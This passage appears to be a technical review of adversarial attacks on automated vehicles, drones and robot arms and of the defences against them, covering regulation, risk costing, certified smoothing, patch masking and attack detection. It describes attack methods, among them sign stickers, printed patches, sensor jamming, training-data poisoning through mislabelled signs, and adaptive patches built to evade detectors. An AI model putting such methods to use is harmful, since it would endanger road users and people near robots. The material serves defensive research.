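It could also mean that investigators don't recognise attacks. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, collects crash reports from companies that operate automated vehicles. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a January 2026 report about a Waymo car and a traffic cone in San Francisco. The report gives the month, place, speed and vehicle, confirms that the automated system was driving, and describes the collision in words. An investigator would also need the camera images and the detector's output to find out whether somebody had tampered with the scene. An attack that causes a needless stop but no collision may never lead to a crash report.

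The share of attacks that investigators recognise, $r$, makes a large difference to what an empty record means. If a fleet drives $n$ miles without a confirmed attack, the true rate of attacks per mile is, with 95% confidence, below about

$$\frac{3}{r\,n}$$

Suppose $n$ is 100 million. If investigators recognise every attack, there is at most about one attack per 33 million miles. If they recognise one in a hundred, there could be one per 330,000 miles.

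Another explanation is that attackers have easier methods. A traffic cone costs a few dollars, and placing one on the bonnet stops any automated car that won't drive with an object there. Someone who wants to bring down a drone can jam its radio link or satellite positioning without knowing anything about its machine-learning models.

Different evidence would support each explanation. An operator could estimate $r$ by secretly staging harmless attacks on its own fleet and counting how many its investigators identify. If they found most of the staged attacks but few real ones, real attacks would probably be rare. Frequent incidents with cones and jamming but few with optimised patterns would suggest that attackers exist but prefer simpler tools, as would a rise in patterns after manufacturers had learned to counter the cones. All of this depends on keeping the right data, and Dede and colleagues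 recommend audit trails that let investigators reconstruct how a vehicle reached a decision.

### The European scenarios

Dede and colleagues also rated five hypothetical attacks.

| Scenario | Impact | Difficulty of detection | Potential to spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered signs or road markings | Medium to high | Easy to hard | Low |
| Remote break-in that slightly alters the data sent to the planner | High | Hard | High |
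| Poisoned training data for stop signs | High | Easy to hard | Medium |
| Malicious update sent from the manufacturer's hacked servers | High to crucial | Medium | High |
| Jamming of sensors and communications, or false satellite signals | High to crucial | Medium | High |

The poisoning scenario starts with a sign shaped like a stop sign that reads "SHOP". Cars stop for it and report an anomaly. A human reviewer decides that it is not a traffic sign and labels it "do not stop", and the manufacturer trains the next update on that label. The attacker then puts a sticker on a real stop sign to change the T into an H. The attacker does not need access to the manufacturer's computers, because the manufacturer introduces the fault itself when it tries to correct the anomaly.

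The ratings are expert opinions expressed in words, without probabilities, so they can't show which scenario deserves the most money. The experts ranked an altered sign low because it affects only the cars that pass it, whereas a malicious update could reach a whole fleet.

A year later, the JRC briefing nevertheless called adversarial examples the main threat to automated vehicles, because most perception systems use deep learning, which is highly susceptible to them. The two judgements are compatible, since one concerns how easily a component fails and the other how far the harm spreads. In the JRC's test, a sticker made a recognition system mistake a stop sign for an end-of-speed-limit sign. The test covered only the recognition system, not a car's response to the sign.

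### What a manufacturer has to demonstrate

UN Regulation 155, the main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity, requires manufacturers to show that they have a system for managing cybersecurity risks and have applied it to the type of vehicle they want to sell. National authorities share the cybersecurity documents through a common database, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Regulation 155 was not on the Council of the EU's list of UN vehicle regulations that could be amended in June 2026.

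A related engineering standard, ISO/SAE 21434, sets out how to analyse cybersecurity risks in vehicles. *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (2025) argues that this standard and the UN rules provide structured ways to find weaknesses in hardware and communications, but assume deterministic components with well-defined behaviour. A learned detector fits that assumption poorly, because nobody can list in advance every image it will misread. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) does address AI in road vehicles, but its subject is unsafe behaviour caused by AI errors, a wider problem than attacks.

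In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules come in two versions, a global technical regulation that countries can write into their own law and UN Regulation 185, which lets countries recognise one another's approvals. Regulation 185 was still pending in early December 2026. The UN Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July, and it counts as adopted unless countries object within six months of the official notice, according to the United Nations (2026).

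GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists what the global version requires of a manufacturer:

- a safety management system
- tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads
- a safety case
- monitoring and reporting after the vehicles are on sale

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. It replaces a single performance threshold, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The vehicle must be as safe as a competent human driver, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT.

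AUTOCRYPT's summary describes cybersecurity as a duty throughout the vehicle's life, in line with Regulation 155, but mentions no test with adversarial inputs. A manufacturer could include such tests in its safety case, and an assessor could ask for them. However, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks. Two manufacturers might therefore present very different evidence about the same attack. Ordinary road tests won't reveal a weakness that only an attacker's pattern triggers.

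The reporting duty may also miss physical attacks. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal to make companies report any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant electronic control unit, one of the car's built-in computers. The earlier wording covered a compromised unit or a manipulated control channel. A sticker on a sign leaves every control unit working as designed, so companies might not regard it as a threat to one, and the official record would then omit attacks that don't require breaking into the car's systems.

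The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, addresses these attacks more directly. Its Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be robust and secure, and lists data poisoning and adversarial examples among the threats that providers must address where appropriate. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca et al., 2025) explains that this duty applies to cars indirectly, because the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adopts or amends more detailed vehicle legislation. That legislation includes *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles.

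The route also depends on which parts of a car count as "safety components". The AI Act's definition includes any component whose failure endangers people. EU machinery law adds that the product must be able to function without the component, as it can without an emergency stop button. A driverless car can't function without its pedestrian detector, so the machinery definition would exclude the component whose failure is most dangerous. Fernández Llorca and colleagues consider the machinery definition unsuitable for automated vehicles and want lawmakers to specify which AI systems count as safety components.

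### A price for the risk

*A Cybersecurity Risk Analysis Framework for Systems with Artificial Intelligence Components* (Camacho, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2024) replaces verbal ratings with probabilities and amounts in euros. Its example, simplified from a real case, is a company that rents out automated cars and has to choose its protections for the coming year.

They divide the car into three blocks. Attackers can enter through perception or location, but can reach the third block, decision and control, only through one of those two. If an attack enters through perception, it reaches the decision block with probability

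$$P=q_P\,q_{D,P}$$

Here $q_P$ is the chance that perception's protection fails, and $q_{D,P}$ is the chance that the decision block then fails too. For an adversarial attack by a skilled terrorist group on an unprotected car, both average 0.96, so $P$ is about 92%. With a module that hardens the learned models, the averages fall to 0.025 and 0.015, which lowers $P$ to about 0.04%.

The term $q_{D,P}$ represents the step from fooling a component to fooling the machine. Simulations do not give a single value for it because the original and redesigned stop-sign patterns had very different effects on the same simulated car.

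The model includes four sources of attack.

| Source | Average attacks per year | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service, such as locking users out of the car | 32 | Number of US transport organisations reported as victims in 2022 |
| Malicious updates and other supply-chain attacks | 2.75 | Reported accidents involving one brand's driver assistance |
| Terrorist group | 4 | Expert judgement |
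| Criminal gang | 3 | Expert judgement |

Camacho and colleagues use adversarial risk analysis, with 10,000 simulations for each attacker, to predict what a terrorist group and a gang will do. The terrorist group chooses between adversarial attacks and jamming, while the gang uses adversarial attacks to steal data. Either can instead attack one of the owner's two rival companies. An attack on a rival causes the owner no loss, so some of the benefit of protection comes from diverting attackers to rivals, which does not make the public safer.

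The owner's losses are financial costs (mainly from stolen data), equipment damage and downtime at €100 an hour. If the terrorist group's adversarial attack passes through perception to the decision block, the owner loses on average about €24,000 in financial costs, €30,000 in equipment damage and €9,000 in downtime. Basic insurance covers 65% of the damage, which reduces the owner's total loss to about €43,500.

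The owner picks the protections with the highest expected utility, where

$$u=1-e^{\rho(l+c)}$$

The loss is $l$, the cost of protection is $c$, and $\rho$ measures aversion to risk. Camacho and colleagues set $\rho$ at $10^{-7}$. For sums of tens of thousands of euros this makes the curve almost straight, so the best choice is in effect the one with the lowest expected total cost. The budget is €3,400, and the law in the example requires at least basic insurance. Of 16 combinations, 12 fit the budget, and these three did best:

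| Protections | Insurance | Yearly cost | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened models; patching and intrusion detection | Basic | €2,300 | €22,835 | €25,135 |
| Hardened models; firewall | Advanced | €2,950 | €43,919 | €46,869 |
| Hardened models; firewall | Basic | €1,800 | €48,186 | €49,986 |

Without new protections, the owner has a 5% chance of losing more than €1.32 million in the year. With the best combination, that threshold falls to €59,520. All three protections with basic insurance would cost €3,450, so raising the limit by €50 would have allowed the comparison to include the fullest protection.

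These figures rest heavily on judgement. The costs and many other inputs come from public sources or from two members of the research team, one an expert in cybersecurity and the other in financial planning. Even the inputs with a statistical basis are loose substitutes. The figure of 32 is the number of victims across a whole country's transport sector, but the model uses it as the number of attacks on a single owner. This figure also dominates the result, because about 90% of these attacks succeed against an unprotected car, at roughly €26,000 each, or about €750,000 a year. All the adversarial attacks in the model would together cost less than €300,000, even if the attackers always chose this owner and always succeeded.

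The assumed strength of the hardening module is also doubtful. In the paper's only measured example, a defence cut the error rate of a handwritten-digit classifier under attack from about 13% to 7%, whereas the case study assumes a fall from 96% to 2.5%.

The decision to buy the module is much more reliable than the predicted loss. The module costs €300, but the insurer then charges €250 less, so adding it to patching and basic insurance costs €50 a year. It therefore pays for itself if it prevents one €43,500 attack in 870 years. The best combination also stayed the same when Camacho and colleagues raised the owner's risk aversion by a factor of up to 10,000.

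The model also leaves deaths out of the owner's losses, which has the opposite effect. It assumes that the terrorist group expects to kill 25 people on average with an adversarial attack on an unprotected car, and it values each death at €6 million when calculating the group's notoriety. A regulator using the same method would have to count those deaths as losses, and at €150 million per attack they would far exceed every other cost in the model.

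## Proofs and trials of defences

In their cost comparison, Camacho and colleagues assumed that a module would stop almost every adversarial attack on a car's perception. Measured results for real defences vary much more, depending on the attack. Some defences make a model's prediction harder to change, some detect attacks, and others help the planner choose safely when a prediction may be wrong. Robust training, which protected some of the simulated walking bodies, gives no guarantee against untested attacks. A certified defence has a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the result.

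### Averaging over noise

The best-known proof concerns randomised smoothing. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each and runs the classifier $f$ on all of them. The smoothed prediction is the most common answer:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c P\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

A small change to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the most common answer stays the same if it had a clear lead. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, calculated how large the change can be. If the leading answer has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, no change smaller than $R$ can alter the prediction:

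$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, where brightness runs from 0 to 1. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 90% of the copies as a stop sign and 10% as a yield sign, $R$ is 0.64. If the shares are 99% and 1%, $R$ is 1.16.

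The proof works for any classifier, however large, but more noise makes the images harder to recognise. The table gives Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs with 1,000 categories.

| Radius | Correct, with a guarantee up to this radius | Correct when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Calculating the guarantee for one image took 100,000 copies and 110 seconds. A prediction from 100 copies, without a calculated radius, took 0.15 seconds, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 2.5 metres. The software abstains when the vote is too close. With 100 copies it abstained on 12% of ordinary images, and an attacker can cause abstentions.

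### From a prediction to a safe speed

Some prediction errors are harmless. A car that mistakes a dry road for a snowy one only drives more slowly than necessary. *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) therefore lists the harmless errors for each road condition. In light rain, for example, "heavy rain" and "snow" are harmless, but "sunny" is not. The runner-up in the formula for $R$ then becomes the most probable harmful answer, which can enlarge the radius but never shrink it.

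Each answer corresponds to a range of cornering stiffness, a measure of how strongly the tyres resist sliding sideways. The range is 20,000 to 40,000 newtons per radian for snow and 80,000 to 120,000 for a sunny day. The controller picks the highest speed at which it can keep the car stable for every value in the range. If the true value is in the range, the guarantee covers the steering as well as the image.

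In a second version, a network predicts the stiffness as a number, and the software takes the median over the noisy copies. If the attacker has changed the image by at most $\epsilon$, the median for the original image lies between two percentiles of the predictions for the altered one:

$$\Phi(-\epsilon/\sigma)\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi(\epsilon/\sigma)$$

With $\sigma$ at 0.5, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles for an $\epsilon$ of 0.25, and the 2nd and 98th for an $\epsilon$ of 1. Protection against a larger attack therefore requires a wider range and a lower speed, and the car may have to stop. The software also adds a margin for the network's ordinary errors.

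Yang and colleagues tested the system on images from the CARLA simulator and two sets of real road photographs. Without an attack, their measure of instability was 0. Attacks on the first version raised it to 200 on the simulated images, and smoothing reduced this to 6.4. On the two sets of photographs, smoothing reduced it from 37.5 to 19.0 and from 61.5 to 6.8, using the noise level that worked best for each set. Smoothing helped the second version more, reducing instability from 200 to 0 on all three sets. However, even without smoothing or an attack, the second version's safe speed on the simulated images was 57% of the first's.

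The proof covers only attacks within the radius and can't correct a prediction that was already wrong, so it is consistent with the instability that remained in the first version. The tests also used a fixed set of images, so they don't show how errors would build up as a car drove.

### Guarantees for a whole series of actions

A guarantee for each separate action can become useless if it fails at a single step. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, instead certify the total reward. Their agent adds noise to every observation before choosing an action. Suppose that without an attack it reaches a given score with probability $p$. If the attacker's changes over the whole run have a combined size of at most $B$, the probability of reaching that score is still at least

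$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

For $p=0.95$, this is 0.87 when $B$ is half of $\sigma$ and 0.74 when $B$ equals $\sigma$. The proof holds even if the attacker watches the agent and adapts at every step. On Pong and a pole-balancing task, the guaranteed average score was higher than what undefended agents scored under a practical attack.

The limit $B$ covers the entire run, so it suits brief attacks. If the attacker spreads the changes evenly over 1,000 steps, each change can be only about a thirtieth of $B$. An attack that lasts a whole journey would quickly exceed the limit.

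In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) extend such guarantees to a decision-maker who dislikes uncertain results. For a total reward $X$ and a negative $\beta$, they use

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log E\left[e^{\beta X}\right]\approx E[X]+\frac{\beta}{2}\mathrm{Var}(X)$$

so variation in the reward counts against a policy. Training agents to avoid some risk generally raised the guaranteed result, especially against larger attacks. Too much risk aversion lowered it, because the policies became overly conservative. The tests used standard control tasks and a problem about when to replace a machine.

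### Why a printed patch needs a different proof

A radius of 1 allows an attacker to change one pixel from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by 8 of the 255 brightness levels. A patch covering 2% of a 224-by-224 image contains about 1,000 pixels. Changing each by half the brightness range gives a total size of

$$0.5\times\sqrt{1000}\approx 16$$

even if the image has only one colour channel. This is five times the largest radius in the table above. Enough noise to cover such a change would also obscure most of the scene.

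A proof for patches can limit the area the attacker controls while allowing any pattern inside it. PatchCleanser, a defence for image classifiers, moves a blank mask across the image so that at least one position hides the whole patch. If the classifier's answers disagree, it adds a second mask at each position in turn. An answer caused by the patch will change when the second mask hides the patch, but if the first mask already hides it, the answer should be correct and stay the same wherever the second mask is placed. If the classifier is right for every pair of masks on the clean image, no patch of the permitted size can change the result.

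*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean ImageNet images correctly and guaranteed the answer on 62.1% for a patch covering 2% of the image. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that on traffic signs, PatchCleanser could guarantee only 4.8% of answers with a normally trained network, because one of its masks can hide the digits that distinguish a 30 sign from an 80.

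Retraining the network on signs with masks over them raised the guaranteed share to 60.0%. Without an attack, the retrained network with the masks was 93.7% accurate, compared with 99.2% for an undefended, normally trained network. Against actual patches, the retrained and defended network was right 85.7% of the time. The original defence, without retraining, was right 74.6% of the time, slightly less often than the same network with no defence. All the patches were digital and covered 2.4% of the image.

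Checking every pair of 36 masks takes 666 runs of the network. In ordinary use, 36 runs are enough when the answers agree, but an attack causes disagreements that require more runs. *CertMask* (2025) calls the original method impractical for real-time use because the number of runs grows with the square of the number of masks.

### Certified movements for a robot arm

Two predicted arm movements are rarely identical, so a robot can't use PatchCleanser's test of exact agreement. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) first measures how much each pair of masks changes a VLA model's movements without an attack. The robot then looks for a movement, predicted with one mask, that stays nearly the same when any second mask is added. One of those second masks must hide the patch, so the chosen movement is close to one that the patch did not influence. A run is certified if every decision in it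 passes this test.

The certificate guarantees that the movements are consistent, but the robot will finish its task only if the model also works well with parts of its view covered. In simulated patch attacks, four models using the defence completed 84% to 94% of their tasks, and 62% to 94% of tasks were both completed and certified.

The physical trial was less successful. A real arm completed nine of ten tasks without a patch, four with the patch, and six with both the patch and the defence. Only three of those six runs had a certificate. The defence's gain of two successes in ten trials could easily be chance.

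Lu and colleagues also chose a strict tolerance that may deny a certificate to up to half of attack-free runs. When a decision fails the test, the robot continues with the least inconsistent movement it found, without a guarantee. With 64 masks, one of the settings the team tried, a certified decision takes at least 66 predictions, and a failed search could take more than 4,000.

### Detecting an attack

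Detection can require much less computation because the software only has to decide whether an image is suspicious. *AD²* tested this approach on two end-to-end driving agents, Transfuser and Interfuser. In CARLA, the agents drove a 1,130-metre route in dense traffic while an attacker blurred the camera images to imitate the effect of sound waves on an image stabiliser, added coloured strips to imitate electromagnetic interference, or inserted ghost objects.

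The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that falls with each collision or traffic violation. The blur had the clearest effect.

| Frames blurred | Transfuser's score | Interfuser's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26.1 |
| All | 0.13 | 1.5 |

At 20 frames a second, blurring every eleventh frame means interfering about twice a second. The other attacks had irregular effects. Interfuser scored 100 in some runs with interference, higher than its score with no attack, so individual scores from this single route are unreliable.

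The detector takes the current and previous images from three cameras with overlapping views. A small neural network summarises each image. One transformer, a network that learns which parts of its input to compare, checks for inconsistencies between the cameras' images, and another checks for abrupt changes between the previous and current images. The detector then labels the current images as normal or as one of the three attacks.

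The detector labelled all 4,450 test samples correctly, taking 0.16 milliseconds for each. An earlier detector reached 98.1% accuracy in 0.26 milliseconds. The test samples came from a different route but contained the same three attacks as the training data, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the detector would handle a new attack.

The test produced no false alarms in 1,780 normal samples, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.17%. At 20 frames a second, that would be about two false alarms a minute. Waiting for five suspicious frames in a row would remove most isolated false alarms but delay the response by a quarter of a second.

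Hickling, Aouf and Spencer (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for attacks in the drone's decision process instead. Altered images cut a simulated drone's success rate on an obstacle course from 97% to 35%. To detect the attacks, they estimated how much each part of the input, or of the network's internal signals, had contributed to the drone's decision. A detector that used estimates from a single step was 80% accurate, while one that used estimates over ten steps was 91% accurate and ran faster.

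Sensors in a robot arm's joints provide another source of evidence because they measure the arm's position without using the camera. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) uses the joint readings to calculate where the arm should appear in the image, then compares this with where the model's visual features indicate an arm. A large mismatch triggers the defence, which finds the parts of the image responsible and makes the model ignore them.

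Comparing the image with the independent measurement of the robot's joints was particularly useful when the attacker added a picture of a second robot arm. A detector's score is the chance that it rates an attacked image as more suspicious than a clean one, so guessing scores 50%. The comparison scored 97%, while five detectors that used only the image averaged between 50% and 78%.

On a real robot arm, a patch reduced success from 19 of 20 attempts to 5 of 20. The defence detected the attack in every attempt and raised success to 16 of 20. This is stronger evidence than *CertVLA*'s ten trials, but the defence offers no guarantee. An attack could escape the check by changing the model's perception of the target object but not of the arm.

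### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. For a detector that gives a patch $p$ a suspicion score $D(p)$, the attacker can search for

$$\max_p\ \big[H(p)-\lambda D(p)\big]$$

where $H$ measures the harm to the machine's behaviour and $\lambda$ sets the importance of avoiding detection. A detector may perform well against old patches and fail against this search, as one monitor did with the drone-attracting umbrella.

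Wang, Xu and Li tested this attack on their own defence in simulation. Patches with a low $\lambda$ still disrupted the robot, but the detector found them. Those with a high $\lambda$ were harder to detect but did little more damage than random noise. A second attack, designed to leave the model's perception of the arm unchanged, had the same trade-off. A better search might still find a patch that disrupts the robot and evades the detector.

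*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass existing defences. Among the defences that locate and remove patches, only PAD, which relies on properties that many patches share, remained largely unaffected.

| Defence | Evidence against an attacker who knows it |
|---|---|
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | Proof for every attack within the radius |
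| Masks on traffic signs, Saxena and colleagues | Proof for certified images; the patches in the trial targeted the undefended network |
| Masks for robot arms, Lu and colleagues | Proof of consistent movements in certified runs |
| Comparison with joint sensors, Wang, Xu and Li | Two adaptive attacks in simulation, both weakened by avoiding detection |
| PAD, a patch remover | Largely unaffected by the adaptive attack tried |
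| SAC, a patch remover | Easily bypassed |
| Camera comparison, *AD²* | No adaptive attack tried |

*AD²* argues that an adaptive attack would need impractically precise sound or electromagnetic signals. That is plausible for the blur and the coloured strips, but it doesn't apply to the ghost objects, which an attacker with access to the digital images could redesign.

### Including the attacker in the decision

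Adversarial risk analysis, the alternative to game theory described earlier, can leave the model unchanged and average over the originals that an attacker might have altered. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, write this as an expected utility. If $x'$ is the input received and $x$ a possible original, the value of decision $d$ is

$$\psi(d)=\sum_i u(d,y_i)\int p(y_i\mid x)\,p(x\mid x')\,dx$$

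The $y_i$ are the possible true classes and $u$ is the utility. An undefended classifier simply treats $x'$ as the original.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a car's camera reads a speed limit of 85 mph. On similar roads, one sign in five says 35 and one in a thousand says 85. If attackers alter one in 10,000 of the 35 signs to read as 85, the probability that this sign really says 35 is

$$\frac{0.2\times 0.0001}{0.2\times 0.0001+0.001}\approx 0.02$$

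If driving at 85 in a 35 zone is assigned a loss of 100 and driving at 35 in an 85 zone a loss of 1, accepting the 85 reading has an expected loss of about 2 and rejecting it about 1. The car should therefore stay at 35, although the reading is probably correct. It would then drive too slowly past most genuine 85 signs.

Calculating $p(x\mid x')$ for real data is harder. Gallego and colleagues draw an original from clean data, simulate what an attacker with uncertain aims would do to it, and keep the original if the result resembles the input received. For images, close matches are so rare that this would take too long, so they compare summaries of the data or simulate the attacks during training instead. In one of their examples, the accuracy of an undefended malware classifier fell from 69% to 53% when the attacker changed one feature of each file, and to 42% with four changes.

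### Comparing sensors and maps

A map could solve the problem in the speed-limit example more directly, much as satellite positioning overrode the steering patches in simulation. The benefit depends on how the software handles conflicting sources.

Suppose a car has two or three sensors, each missing 1% of pedestrians and reporting a pedestrian at 1% of empty crossings. The sensors' ordinary errors are independent, and an attacker fully controls one sensor.

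| Car brakes when | Misses without attack | False stops without attack | Attacker hides a pedestrian | Attacker invents one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors reports a pedestrian | 0.01% | 2% | 1% | 100% |
| Both of two sensors do | 2% | 0.01% | 100% | 1% |
| At least two of three do | 0.03% | 0.03% | 2% | 2% |

With two sensors, the designer has to choose which attack to allow. A third sensor protects against both, but it costs money and doesn't help if one object can fool two sensors at once.

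Two models that use the same camera are less independent than two that use different sensors. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares a model that draws boxes around objects with one that outlines their shapes. This costs less than adding another sensor. It can detect an attack that affects the models differently, but not one that makes both miss the same pedestrian.

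### When stopping helps the attacker

Once the software detects a possible attack, it can hand control to a simple fallback controller. *AD²* suggests one with a few actions calculated in advance, such as parking safely, but leaves this to future work. Its detector only labels images, so the trial doesn't show whether an alarm would prevent a crash.

Interfuser already has a safety controller that restricts its actions, and the attacks generally harmed it less than they harmed Transfuser. The two agents differ in other ways, so the controller may not explain the whole difference. Even with no attacker present, the controller made Interfuser stop unnecessarily so often that it ran out of time after 74% of the route.

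An attacker who wants to block a road can exploit this caution by triggering the detector, for example with an obvious blur, so that the fallback stops the car. Forcing a smoothed classifier to abstain could have the same result if the car stops whenever it has no prediction. Stopping on a motorway may cause a rear-end collision, and an attacker can easily steal a drone that lands whenever it detects an attack.

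Yang and colleagues also tested attacks meant only to slow the car. On the simulated images, the undefended car's safe speed fell from 29.4 to 27.4 according to their table, but from about 28 to 13 according to their text. With smoothing, it stayed at 29.4. A defence can thus protect against needless slowing as well as dangerous speed, provided the smoothed prediction remains accurate.

The fallback should also take account of where the car would stop. In the earlier braking example, stopping cost 1, and it became better than slowing once the probability of a pedestrian passed about 0.0027. If stopping in fast traffic costs 30 because another car may run into the back, that boundary rises to

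$$\frac{30-0.2}{300}\approx 0.1$$

An attacker who raises the estimated probability to 1% would then slow the car instead of stopping it in its lane.
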